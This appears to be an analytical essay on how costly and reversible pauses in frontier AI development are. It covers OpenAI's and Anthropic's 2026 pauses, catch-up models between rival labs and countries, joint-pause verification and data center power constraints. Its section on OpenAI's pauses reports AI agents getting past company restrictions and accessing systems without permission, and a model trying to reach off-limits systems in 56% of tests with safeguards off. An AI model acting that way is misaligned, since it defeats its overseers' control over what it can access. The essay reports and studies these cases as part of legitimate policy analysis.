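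Bostrom finds burning a lead, where the leading developer uses its head start to pause, relatively attractive because such a pause ends by itself. A government moratorium could last too long, and a tightly enforced international ban has the greatest risk of becoming permanent because it would leave nowhere for development to continue. Burning a lead is the most reversible of these options but also the shortest, since Bostrom puts current leads at a few months at most.

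### The replies to Bostrom

Most critics object to what Bostrom counts. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that the calculation ignores future generations and considers people's well-being instead of what they want. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes the gamble. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, observes that existing people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter, habryka, argues that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Another objection is that badly aligned AI, or AI that obeys only a few powerful people, might leave many people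 worse off than dead.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider this viewpoint the whole truth and was working out one part of a more complex ethical view. He acknowledges in the paper that very long delays can be best if future generations count, as he argued in 2003, so the 97% figure is a poor guide for anyone who cares whether humanity continues. The longer view still allows some gambles, however. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and found that selfish actors should accept even more.

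These objections mostly don't affect the case for a late pause, because it depends on a prediction about when safety research will be most productive. The prediction is plausible, but Bostrom assumes it without measuring it. A developer that follows his advice must also recognise the right moment and be able to stop then, possibly with rivals only weeks behind. Carlsmith therefore wants to start "building the brakes" now, so that people can restrain AI if stronger evidence appears. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill also put a very high value on being able to slow down later. Preparing that option requires some sacrifice today, but far less than a pause, and the option is useful even to people who disagree about when to use it.

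## Paused releases and training runs in 2026

An option to slow down later is useful only if a developer can stop and start again. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026 with training runs and finished models. These pauses ought to be the easiest measures to undo, because the developer keeps its chips, its buildings and most of its staff. Most of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which AI agents got past the company's restrictions and accessed systems without permission.

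| Measure | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Claude Mythos | February to June | Release |
| Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Several weeks in the summer | Return of both, with updates on November 9 |
| OpenAI pauses RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks between July 20 and August 18 | Gradual return under new security rules |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | Restart under new security rules |
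| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Restart without live internet access |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | From September 28 | Open-ended |
| Anthropic delays its next pretraining run | November to January, at least | Still in force on December 1 |

### OpenAI's summer pause

On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service that supplies isolated software environments for its training runs, then restored it with much tighter restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Computing used for reinforcement learning (RL) fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work around the new restrictions. OpenAI also stopped all RL for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It announced this pause only on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), without giving the start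 and end dates. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI resumed the work in stages. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each workload separately, starting with safety and alignment research. On August 18, many workloads involving Astra, its next model, were still waiting to move to more secure environments. The company's largest planned RL run, meant for a future version of Astra, restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 1, some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. The "two-week pause" was therefore part of a disruption that lasted at least 43 days, from July 20 to September 1.

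The difference can't be treated as restoration time, though, because a second measure caused some of the idleness in late August. On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capability, which roughly means it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. The company then restricted work on Astra further. Its figures don't separate the effects of the two measures.

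The second measure has the better numbers. In the week after August 7, the chips allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says the rise offset about 85% of the fall. Those figures are enough to work out the rest. If Astra-class work had A chips beforehand and other models had O, then

0.172 × O ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so O was about 2.9 times A. Astra had about a quarter of the chips in these workloads, and the total in use fell by only about 2%.

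The restriction disrupted OpenAI's work little because the company could still put its chips to good use. It was also a weak restraint, since the most capable model got less training while the others got more. OpenAI expects to use compute affected by new controls for other research. Restricting a single model probably does little to disrupt or restrain a developer, because the developer can use the chips elsewhere. In July, by contrast, OpenAI had restricted an environment that many models shared, which left fewer other uses for the chips.

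### What it cost to start again

OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure in dollars or weeks. Engineers had to isolate workloads from each other and from the internet, remove shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduce standing access rights. Most of this work is a restart cost, because OpenAI had to do it only once and would not resume without it. Part of the spending bought security that the company will keep using, so counting all of it as a loss would overstate what the pause cost.

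Monitoring is an ongoing use of compute. OpenAI now runs automated detectors over all RL training and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, and it estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. If it had a fixed amount of inference compute and monitored all the original work, about 83% (100/120) would be left for that work. The actual share varies a lot between workloads, and not every workload needs monitoring.

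The 20% overhead from monitoring doesn't quite fit as either a restart cost or a residual loss. The pause did not cause it, since OpenAI would have incurred the same overhead if it had introduced the monitoring without pausing anything. But the company had decided not to train these models without monitoring, and in that sense training never returned to its earlier level of expense. The 20% therefore belongs in an estimate of what training requires under the new safety standard, but not in an estimate of the effect of the pause itself.

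Under the new rules, staff should also pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it is false. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate tasks too, including defensive security work. In ChatGPT, a user may have to review an action before the task continues, but when software calls the model directly, the task stops.

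The benefit of the delay to OpenAI is harder to judge. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach off-limits systems in 56% of cases when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI credits several long-running alignment projects for Astra's behaviour, so at most part of the improvement came from the weeks of delay. The company had to pause again nineteen days after publishing this result.

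### Eleven days in September

Reports differ on when the second pause began. Some date the incident behind it to September 2. OpenAI's October 23 post, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, puts the restart on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. That implies a start date of September 20, which The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* also gives. A pause that began on September 2 would have lasted 29 days.

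OpenAI stopped more kinds of work this time, including its own staff's use of its frontier models (internal inference). Losing that use may have slowed its research more than the halt in training did. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays from AI agents for every human workday. If the pause had removed every agent, the organisation would have lost about three quarters of its combined human and agent working hours. The actual loss was surely smaller, because the pause covered only the most capable models and an hour of an agent's work is probably worth less than an hour of a researcher's. If researchers keep handing more work to agents, a developer will lose more work each time it pauses internal use.

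During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed. The option-value argument depends on developers learning something during a pause, and OpenAI did learn whether its defences would withstand attack. That is a narrower question than whether its next model will be safe.

When OpenAI resumed training on October 1, it removed live internet access, and its frontier models now practise on stored copies of web pages. This might make them somewhat worse at tasks on the real web, or it might make no difference. If they are worse, training resumed after 11 days but did not return to its earlier level, and the restoration time, as defined, would be longer than 11 days.

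OpenAI could restart this quickly partly because it didn't need anyone's consent. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI risks, had found weaknesses in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified the fixes. A rule requiring outside verification before a restart would have extended the pause by however long the verification took.

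On September 28, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI can still release the model later, though few people may want it if a better one is available by then. The company would lose less if it could carry its improvements into a successor.

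### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest delay also concerned a finished model. The company held back Claude Mythos from February to June and gave only limited access to an early version, Mythos Preview. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. Anthropic could still sell the model in June, but it couldn't get back the time in which rivals had nothing comparable.

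Amodei wrote more broadly in November that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead. He has an interest in stressing the sacrifice, since it supports his case that a safety-minded company can lead the industry, and his phrase "a significant chunk" is too vague to check. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that OpenAI has also acknowledged competitive disadvantages. Still, Mythos is the case where a developer came closest to saying how much it had lost.

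Offering Fable 5 and Mythos 5 again after the export-control suspension probably took Anthropic little technical work. Customers had to use something else during the suspension, and some may have stayed with it. Anthropic also halted some evaluations and paused some RL training environments that summer, but it still released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22.

Anthropic has explained its pretraining delay more fully than its other measures. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's announcement, in which he says that no security incident prompted the delay. The company wanted to protect its model weights better and improve alignment before training the next generation. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching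 models internally and commercially, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Much of what Anthropic gave up in the pause was staff for model development. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff moved indefinitely to safety and security work, mainly from the RL, pretraining and inference teams. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are to follow. Pretraining could therefore begin in January with fewer people than it would have had in November. Anthropic can move these staff back at any time, so this loss is far easier to reverse than resignations would be. In return, the company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI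 model* (2026), though the benefit is hard to judge without knowing how many were serious.

People disagree sharply about how much six weeks matters. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, losing the full six weeks would halve it. A delay also matters more when progress is fast, and METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

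Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gets a very different result. He works at the AI Futures Project, whose model of AI progress suggests that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. In the same model, Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research has a larger effect. If the company kept to that rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of the research would be delayed by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait probably matters more because it applies to each new model, whereas the pretraining delay happens once.

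Both could be right, since Amodei is comparing Anthropic with its rivals and Lifland is estimating when AI becomes dangerous. A model that reaches customers six weeks late may lose sales to a competitor even if the research behind it barely slowed. But Lifland's figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and Amodei's come from treating a delay to one stage as a delay to everything. The loss to Anthropic's lead is probably between a few days and six weeks.

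Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but the rise is poor evidence about what the delay cost. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding them. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay in its stock market filing of October 26, which said it had recently put off pretraining by "more than a month". The blog's author complains that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts, but still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

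### Whether OpenAI lost ground

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3 with leading scores, only 45 days after the July shutdown. Those scores don't show that the pauses were harmless, because OpenAI had a version of Astra capable enough to cause alarm by August 7, so much of the work was already complete. The large runs that OpenAI held back longest were for future versions, and any damage would appear in those models. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could compare it with other models.

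OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and even a short delay can matter commercially. Astra was on the market for 19 days before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. If OpenAI had launched two weeks earlier and Anthropic had kept to the same date, Astra would have had 33 days. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether an earlier launch was possible, because the safeguards needed work whether or not training stopped.

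The comparison with Anthropic is also difficult because both companies held back models or training during 2026, partly in the same months. If OpenAI kept its place, that might be because short pauses are harmless, or because its closest rival was slowing down too. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a case where one developer paused while its rivals continued at full speed, and none of these cases meets that condition.

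The pauses also spared developers most of the losses that a pause could cause. OpenAI kept using its chips for other models and kept developing products for customers. Researchers may be willing to wait 11 days but not a year, so multiplying the losses from an 11-day pause by 33 would not give the losses from a one-year pause.

OpenAI's chip use fell by only about 2% after August 7 because researchers could switch to models outside the new restrictions. If all training were halted, they would have no other models to switch to, and the company would have to find enough paying customers for the spare computing or leave it idle.

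## How the speed of AI progress changes what can be recovered

A developer that stops all work for three months misses the progress its rivals make in that time. In an industry where products change slowly, it could return to find similar products on sale. Frontier AI changes so fast that a developer could lose its competitive position during the same pause, and a two-year delay could leave it with models few people would pay for.

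### From months to capability

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. More recent estimates fall in between. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, calculated 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using a stricter version of METR's measure that requires an 80% success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives about four months.

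Suppose a developer makes no progress for 24 months, starting when the best models have a time horizon of one hour, meaning they can do one-hour tasks. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles six times during the delay and reaches 64 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it doubles about 3.4 times and reaches about 11 hours. At the four-month rate, each four months cut from the delay halves the increase the developer has to match. A developer that loses one data center for 24 months falls less far behind, because it can keep working at its other sites.

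For shorter pauses, the Epoch Capabilities Index is easier to use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. The best score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so a developer that stops for three months falls about 3.5 to 3.8 points behind the trend. In September 2026 about 2 points, or roughly seven weeks of progress, separated the top two developers. If the leader had stopped for three months while its rival kept to the trend, the leader would have resumed more than 1.5 points behind.

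However, the median stay at the top of the index has also been about seven weeks. Developers often lose first place without pausing, so losing it is weak evidence of lasting damage. A developer that paused for long enough would also have to compete with open models, whose weights anyone can download for free. On a separate index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 led in late September with 58, while the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best open model. That gap can't be converted into months without knowing how quickly scores on that index rise.

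These measures are too imprecise to settle a close case. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level by the spring of 2026. The 64-fold figure therefore extends a trend into a range that METR can't yet measure reliably. In March, METR also made a correction to its method that lowered recent values by up to 20%, equivalent to more than a month of progress at a four-month doubling time. Epoch's scores for OpenAI's o1 model differ by 0.4 points between two editions of its tables, which is a fifth of the gap between the top two developers.

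Both measures also leave out models that nobody outside the company has tested. A developer that holds back a finished model may appear to have fallen behind when it has only delayed a release. A pause rarely stops all work, which is why Lifland expects Anthropic's six-week delay to push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The 3.5 to 3.8 points are close to the most that a developer could lose from a three-month pause at the current rate of progress.

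### Whether delay compounds

Progress may speed up further as AI systems take over more of the research, but it does not necessarily follow that each month of delay is a greater loss than the one before.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, has a model that helps to test this idea. It covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period at the rate

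speed of progress = φ(F) × √(research compute)

Here φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of capability F. Gan assumes φ rises tenfold over the period and a lab's compute doubles every six months. Because speed grows with the square root of compute, a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. At full speed, the whole period takes 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half of the scale and only about three on the second.

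If two identical labs start three months apart, then by Gan's formula the early lab has covered only about 4% of the scale when the late one starts. When the early lab finishes, the late one is about halfway. The gap in capability is now twelve times as large, but the late lab is still exactly three months behind.

Which of the two matters depends on what people expect to happen before the late lab finishes. If a country or company could do something decisive with a temporary advantage, three months near the end could be disastrous. If the advantage only brings in a few months of extra sales, the late lab may recover well enough. The delay could also grow longer if the leader used its better models to earn money and bought compute that the late lab couldn't afford. Gan assumes the labs are identical, which leaves out that possibility.

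On the other hand, any given capability gets easier to reach over time. In his work on risk ceilings, Gan shows that a lab that starts a year late can follow the original path month for month while using one eighth of its compute for research instead of half, because its compute has quadrupled in the meantime. It can use the rest for customers or safety research. This calculation counts only the growth in compute. Better chips and methods, along with whatever rivals have published, would make the original path even easier to follow.

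For the same reason, a lab that slows down loses less time than one might expect. Gan finds that a lab that cuts the share of its compute used for research from 50% to 25% finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because the slower lab has more compute in the later stages than the faster lab had when it reached them.

A developer that returns from a pause can probably get back to its old level of capability quite cheaply. Regaining its old rank will cost more, because its rivals have had the same savings and used them to advance further. Compounding progress is therefore a better argument against pausing late in a period of rapid progress than against pausing early.

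### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Whether a country that halts AI development keeps its lead depends on how fast the follower can progress without copying it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need a year to catch up after a halt. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models, and from using algorithms that Americans discovered. If American progress stopped, China would have less and less new work to copy.

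Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this into a formula. Let G be the capability gap between leader and follower. The follower advances in two ways: its own research adds a each month, and copying closes a share δ of the gap each month. If the leader halts, the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

At first the follower moves fast because there is a lot to copy. As the gap shrinks, the copying slows down and only the follower's own research is left. The gap reaches zero after

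T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG/a

The variable u is the ratio of what the follower gets by copying the leader to what it achieves by itself when the halt begins. When u is small, the follower depends little on the leader, so halting the leader barely slows the follower.

Before the halt, a follower that was keeping pace was moving at a + δG per month, so its lag in months was L = G/(a + δG). Dividing one time by the other gives

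T/L = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

If a six-month lead lasts 12 months, T/L is 2, which requires u ≈ 3.9. Then δ = ln(4.9)/12 ≈ 0.133, so the follower closes about 13% of the gap each month through copying, which accounted for roughly 80% of its progress before the halt. The gap equals six months of the leader's normal progress. Before the halt, the follower covered one month's worth each month, 0.8 by copying and 0.2 by its own research. Copying slows as the gap shrinks, so just before the follower draws level, it covers only 0.2 months' worth each month.

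This calculation can't confirm that China would need a year, because the year is one of its inputs. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which says its proposals came from most of a week's brainstorming. Nobody has measured a or δ. If catching up still takes 12 months, copying would have to supply 94% of the follower's progress with a four-month lead, or 58% with an eight-month lead.

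The result is also very sensitive to the length of the lead. With δ still at 0.133, a follower that keeps pace five months behind would catch a halted leader in about 8 months, while one seven months behind would need about 20. A one-month error in estimating the lead can therefore change the length of a safe pause by several months. A government that planned to stop for 11 months because it estimated its lead at six months would be overtaken if the lead were really five.

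In a fuller version with growing compute, Gan needs a δ of about 0.106 to reproduce the same two judgments. This implies that the follower's own research produces as much as 1.7% of the leader's compute would, which seems low for a country with several capable AI developers. If copying supplied 41% of the follower's progress instead of 81%, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months. If the follower relied on its own research alone, it would catch up in 6 months, and the leader would gain no extra time.

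### Theft, copying and secrecy

The formula treats copying as gradual, but a thief could take a whole model at once. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from having security that could withstand a foreign state. If China stole the weights of the best American model, most of the gap would disappear that day, and even a one-month pause would be unsafe where a 12-month pause had been safe before.

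One could argue that poor security makes stopping reckless, because the lead is less solid than it looks. The AI Futures Project draws nearly the opposite conclusion. If China can steal whatever American companies build, racing to very capable AI means China gets it soon afterwards. Slowing capabilities while improving security as fast as possible might leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. A slower American frontier would also give Chinese companies weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

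This argument depends on companies using the pause to improve security. If they don't, the model is just as easy to steal, and it stays at the frontier for longer. Gan calculates that if better security halved the rate of copying, the catch-up time would increase from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as restrictions on chip exports might do, would increase it to 13.5. The calculation doesn't include what either measure would cost or whether it would work.

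Restraint measures can also make copying easier if they require companies to publish research or open their records to inspectors. In the six-month example, doubling the rate of copying would cut the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8. For this reason, the AI Futures Project prefers that the United States publish all its AI research under an agreement with China rather than alone. It adds that the United States would lose less by publishing if Chinese companies were going to steal the secrets anyway.

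Secrecy also makes a lead hard to measure. A leader can compare its best model with the best model its rival has released, but it can't see what the rival is keeping back, so this comparison may be a poor measure of its actual lead. Because the catch-up time is so sensitive to the size of the lead, a leader that can't observe its rivals' internal models should plan for a much shorter pause than its best estimate allows.

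### Companies have less room than countries

For a follower that keeps pace, the two equations combine into a simpler one:

T = −ln(1 − δL) / δ

With δ still at 0.133, a one-month lead lasts only about 1.1 months after the leader stops. A rival that close has little to gain from copying and must be doing nearly all of its research itself, so it hardly slows down when the leader stops. The gap of 2 index points in September 2026, worth about 1.7 months, would last about 1.9 months.

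The answer would be different for a rival with weak research of its own. If the follower in the country example were behind by only one month of the leader's progress, it would need about 3.8 months to close the gap. But it couldn't have stayed that close while the leader was moving at full speed, and would have been falling back towards a six-month lag. The leading American developers don't appear to be in this position, since each has its own large research programme. Ideas may also travel faster between neighbouring companies than between countries. If copying closed half the gap every month, a one-month lead would last only 1.4 months.

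A country that believes the AI Futures Project's estimates could therefore halt for most of a year and still be first. Its leading company could halt for perhaps five to eight weeks and keep its lead. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would have used up most or all of that time if the company had also stopped its other research.

Gan tries to estimate how much the fear of losing rank affects a company's choices. In the model, three labs race through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a single rule set the pace for all three and served only their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the chance from 75% to about 73%, but a lab still refuses it. About nine tenths of its reluctance comes from commercial competition, and the rest comes from impatience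 and because part of the danger falls on other labs.

Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, and the size of the contest's effect partly reflects that choice. The direction of the effect is more informative. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so it gives up its position for a fraction of the safety that a common rule would bring.

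Gan also considers an extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so none would lose its position by waiting, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Actual open releases come late and leave out much of the research, and foreign rivals can use them too. Still, the example shows that a company's pause is hard to reverse mainly because its lead depends on knowledge others don't have.

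### Slowing down uses up the lead too

A leader that slows down instead of stopping may never lose first place. If it continues at speed v, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ, which is positive as long as v is greater than a, the speed of the follower's own research. In the six-month example, a is 0.2 of the leader's normal speed, so a leader that drops to half speed stays ahead indefinitely, and the gap settles at a little over two months of progress at its former speed.

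But the slower leader has lost much of its ability to stop later. With the smaller gap, the follower could catch a halted leader in just under seven months instead of 12. This is a drawback of slowing down now for anyone who wants to save a full pause for a more dangerous moment, even if the ranking doesn't change.

Gan simulates several measures from the AI Futures Project's list while a foreign follower races at full speed. The catch-up time starts at 12 months in each case. The table gives the leader's shortest catch-up time at any point and the chance of a global catastrophe.

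| What the leader does | Shortest catch-up time | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 9.9 months | 80% |
| Moves compute from customers until safety research has 25% | 9.9 months | 57% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of compute, with 25% for safety | 4.5 months | 41% |
| Does research only with older models | 3.9 months | 87% |
| Keeps monthly risk below a ceiling | 1.5 months | 97% |
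| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 0 months | 29% |

A full pause uses up the entire lead, but it does so early, when models are less dangerous, and it greatly reduces risk. The risk ceiling and the rule about older models do worse than no restraint in this simulation, although both make the leader's own development safer. They slow the leader most at the end of the takeoff period, so the follower gets close to the leader while building very capable AI less carefully. The AI Futures Project prefers slowing down late because better models make safety research more productive. Gan's simulation assumes a constant rate of safety learning, which makes a late slowdown look worse.

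The percentages also assume that the danger ends for everyone once either country completes the takeoff period safely. If each country must get through it separately, the chance of catastrophe is 94% even with the 12-month pause, and 99% with no restraint. The catch-up times don't depend on that assumption, so they are more useful for judging what the leader could still recover.

### Why a joint pause becomes harder to keep

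If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. Gan points out that the leader is protected by both this gap and the time it would have to respond if the follower secretly resumed. That time gets shorter during the pause, so the countries may not be able to continue it for as long as they like.

This is because compute keeps growing while research stands still. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier. If it cheats after one year of honest restraint, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. The simple formula shows why, since doubling the follower's own research speed, a, cuts the catch-up time in the six-month example from 12 months to about 8.2, and doubling it again cuts the time to about 5.2.

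An inspection system that was good enough at the start may therefore fail later. If the follower cheats in month 12 and inspectors discover it 10 months later, they have met a one-year detection target, but the follower passed the leader more than a month before the discovery. Someone who looked only at the two countries' best models would have seen no change in the gap during the first year, and so no reason to tighten the inspections.

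Gan then asks how long two governments would be willing to stay in such an agreement, using invented payoffs. Each government gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 in an open race. If the other government detects the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. Once the chance of such detection reaches 32%, cheating is worth no more on average than keeping the pause, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is about 2.5.

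As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have fewer months in which to reach that 32%, so the governments must pay for more inspection. Neither government will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding the race. With the inspection costs Gan chose, the agreement becomes too expensive once the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8 of a planned 36. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9.

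More evenly matched countries would have less time. Even at the start, a follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so there would be no agreement at the original inspection costs. These dates depend on made-up payoffs and shouldn't be read as forecasts. But the mechanism requires only a frozen frontier and growing compute, and most proposed joint pauses would have both.

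A leader that falls behind during a joint pause may also be able to recover. In one of Gan's cases, the follower cheats from the first day and overtakes the leader, which waits out the full 36 months. The leader still finishes the takeoff period first, at month 39.6, because the follower, once ahead, has nobody left to copy and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. This is reassuring only if the follower's research is that slow and the follower does nothing decisive while it is ahead.

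### Compute overhang

The leader in that example completes 18 months of development in 3.6 months after it restarts. It can move this fast because an overhang, in this case extra compute, builds up during the pause.

The arithmetic is short. In Gan's model, a lab's research capacity doubles every year. Starting at 1, it has to accumulate for 18 months to finish. A lab that pauses for the first 12 months begins with a capacity of 2, and has to make up the same total from there:

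finish date = 12 × log₂(2^(pause/12) + 2^(18/12) − 1)

For a 12-month pause, this gives month 23.2, so the lab finishes only 5.2 months late, as Gan reports. The same formula gives the other rows.

| Pause at the start | Time to finish after restarting | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 0 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

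The overhang helps a paused developer recover its own schedule, but it does much less to restore its rank among rivals. The developer automatically regains more than half of the time lost to a one-year pause, but only gradually, and it reaches its first milestone after the restart a full 12 months late. A rival that was one month behind and never stopped would finish in month 19, more than four months before the lab that paused.

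Faster progress after a pause is a mixed result for safety. A 12-month pause shortens the second half of the capability scale from about 2.9 months to about 2.1, so people have less time to notice and correct a problem at the point where Gan expects most of the danger. Because of the danger of such a burst after a long international agreement, the AI Futures Project proposed that countries be able to destroy each other's compute.

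Gan finds that the overhang isn't always harmful. A 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety researchers learned nothing during it, because the lab would spend less time running each dangerous model. The same pause would raise the risk if it began after about month 12.8, because the lab would spend the year with a more dangerous model. The favourable result assumes that moving to a stronger model is equally risky whether a lab does it quickly or slowly. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, an early pause in which researchers learn nothing could also raise the risk.

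The size of the overhang also depends on who pauses and what happens to the compute. A lab that uses its spare chips to serve customers can move them back to research later, so its overhang is about the same as that of a lab that leaves them idle. A company that pauses alone for a few weeks builds up little overhang. If its compute doubles every six months, it grows by about 19% during a six-week pause, which makes the company's research about 9% faster.

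These figures hold only if the developer keeps adding compute during the pause. If its compute stayed flat for 12 months, it would finish the full 12 months late. A developer that expects a long pause may well stop ordering chips and building data centers, either because it earns less or because it doubts it will ever need them. The pause would then end with little overhang, but the developer could also recover much less of the lost time.

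## Data centers, power contracts and grid connections

Restarting data center construction after a pause takes longer than restarting a training run, partly because the developer may have to wait years for electricity. A one-gigawatt (GW) site would use more than 1% of the record demand on the main Texas grid, which was a little over 90 GW according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026). Even Microsoft left a British AI project in October 2026 because of electricity delays, according to *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026).

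### From land to a running site

The developer first secures land, often through an option that lets it buy or lease later. It also needs permits. In Texas, a state agency has to approve air pollution from any generators and stormwater runoff from the building site.

The grid operator then studies whether its lines can carry the extra power. In most of Texas, the operator is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which in 2026 began to study requests of 75 megawatts (MW) or more in groups. Developers had to apply for the first group, Batch Zero, by July 2026. ERCOT planned to deliver the study results by April 9, 2027, and expected to publish the final transmission plan that fall. Most of the projects expected to be running by 2030, according to ERCOT. Each developer also has to submit a computer model of how its site will behave on the grid. By August 2026, ERCOT had reviewed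 290 of these models and accepted about 18% at the first attempt, according to its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026).

After the study, the developer signs a connection agreement. The developer also needs transformers to lower the voltage from the transmission lines and switchgear to disconnect circuits safely. ERCOT's checklist for the more advanced projects includes a declaration about equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive. As proof, a developer can show purchase orders, delivery schedules and binding contracts with its builders.

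Developers can avoid some of the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power, if they can get gas turbines. Microsoft's planned campus in Pecos, Texas, would have about 2 GW and start on power from a gas plant next door before joining the grid, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth*. SpaceX, which trains the Grok models, may be moving fastest. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, examines whether the company could have more than 10 GW by the end of 2027.

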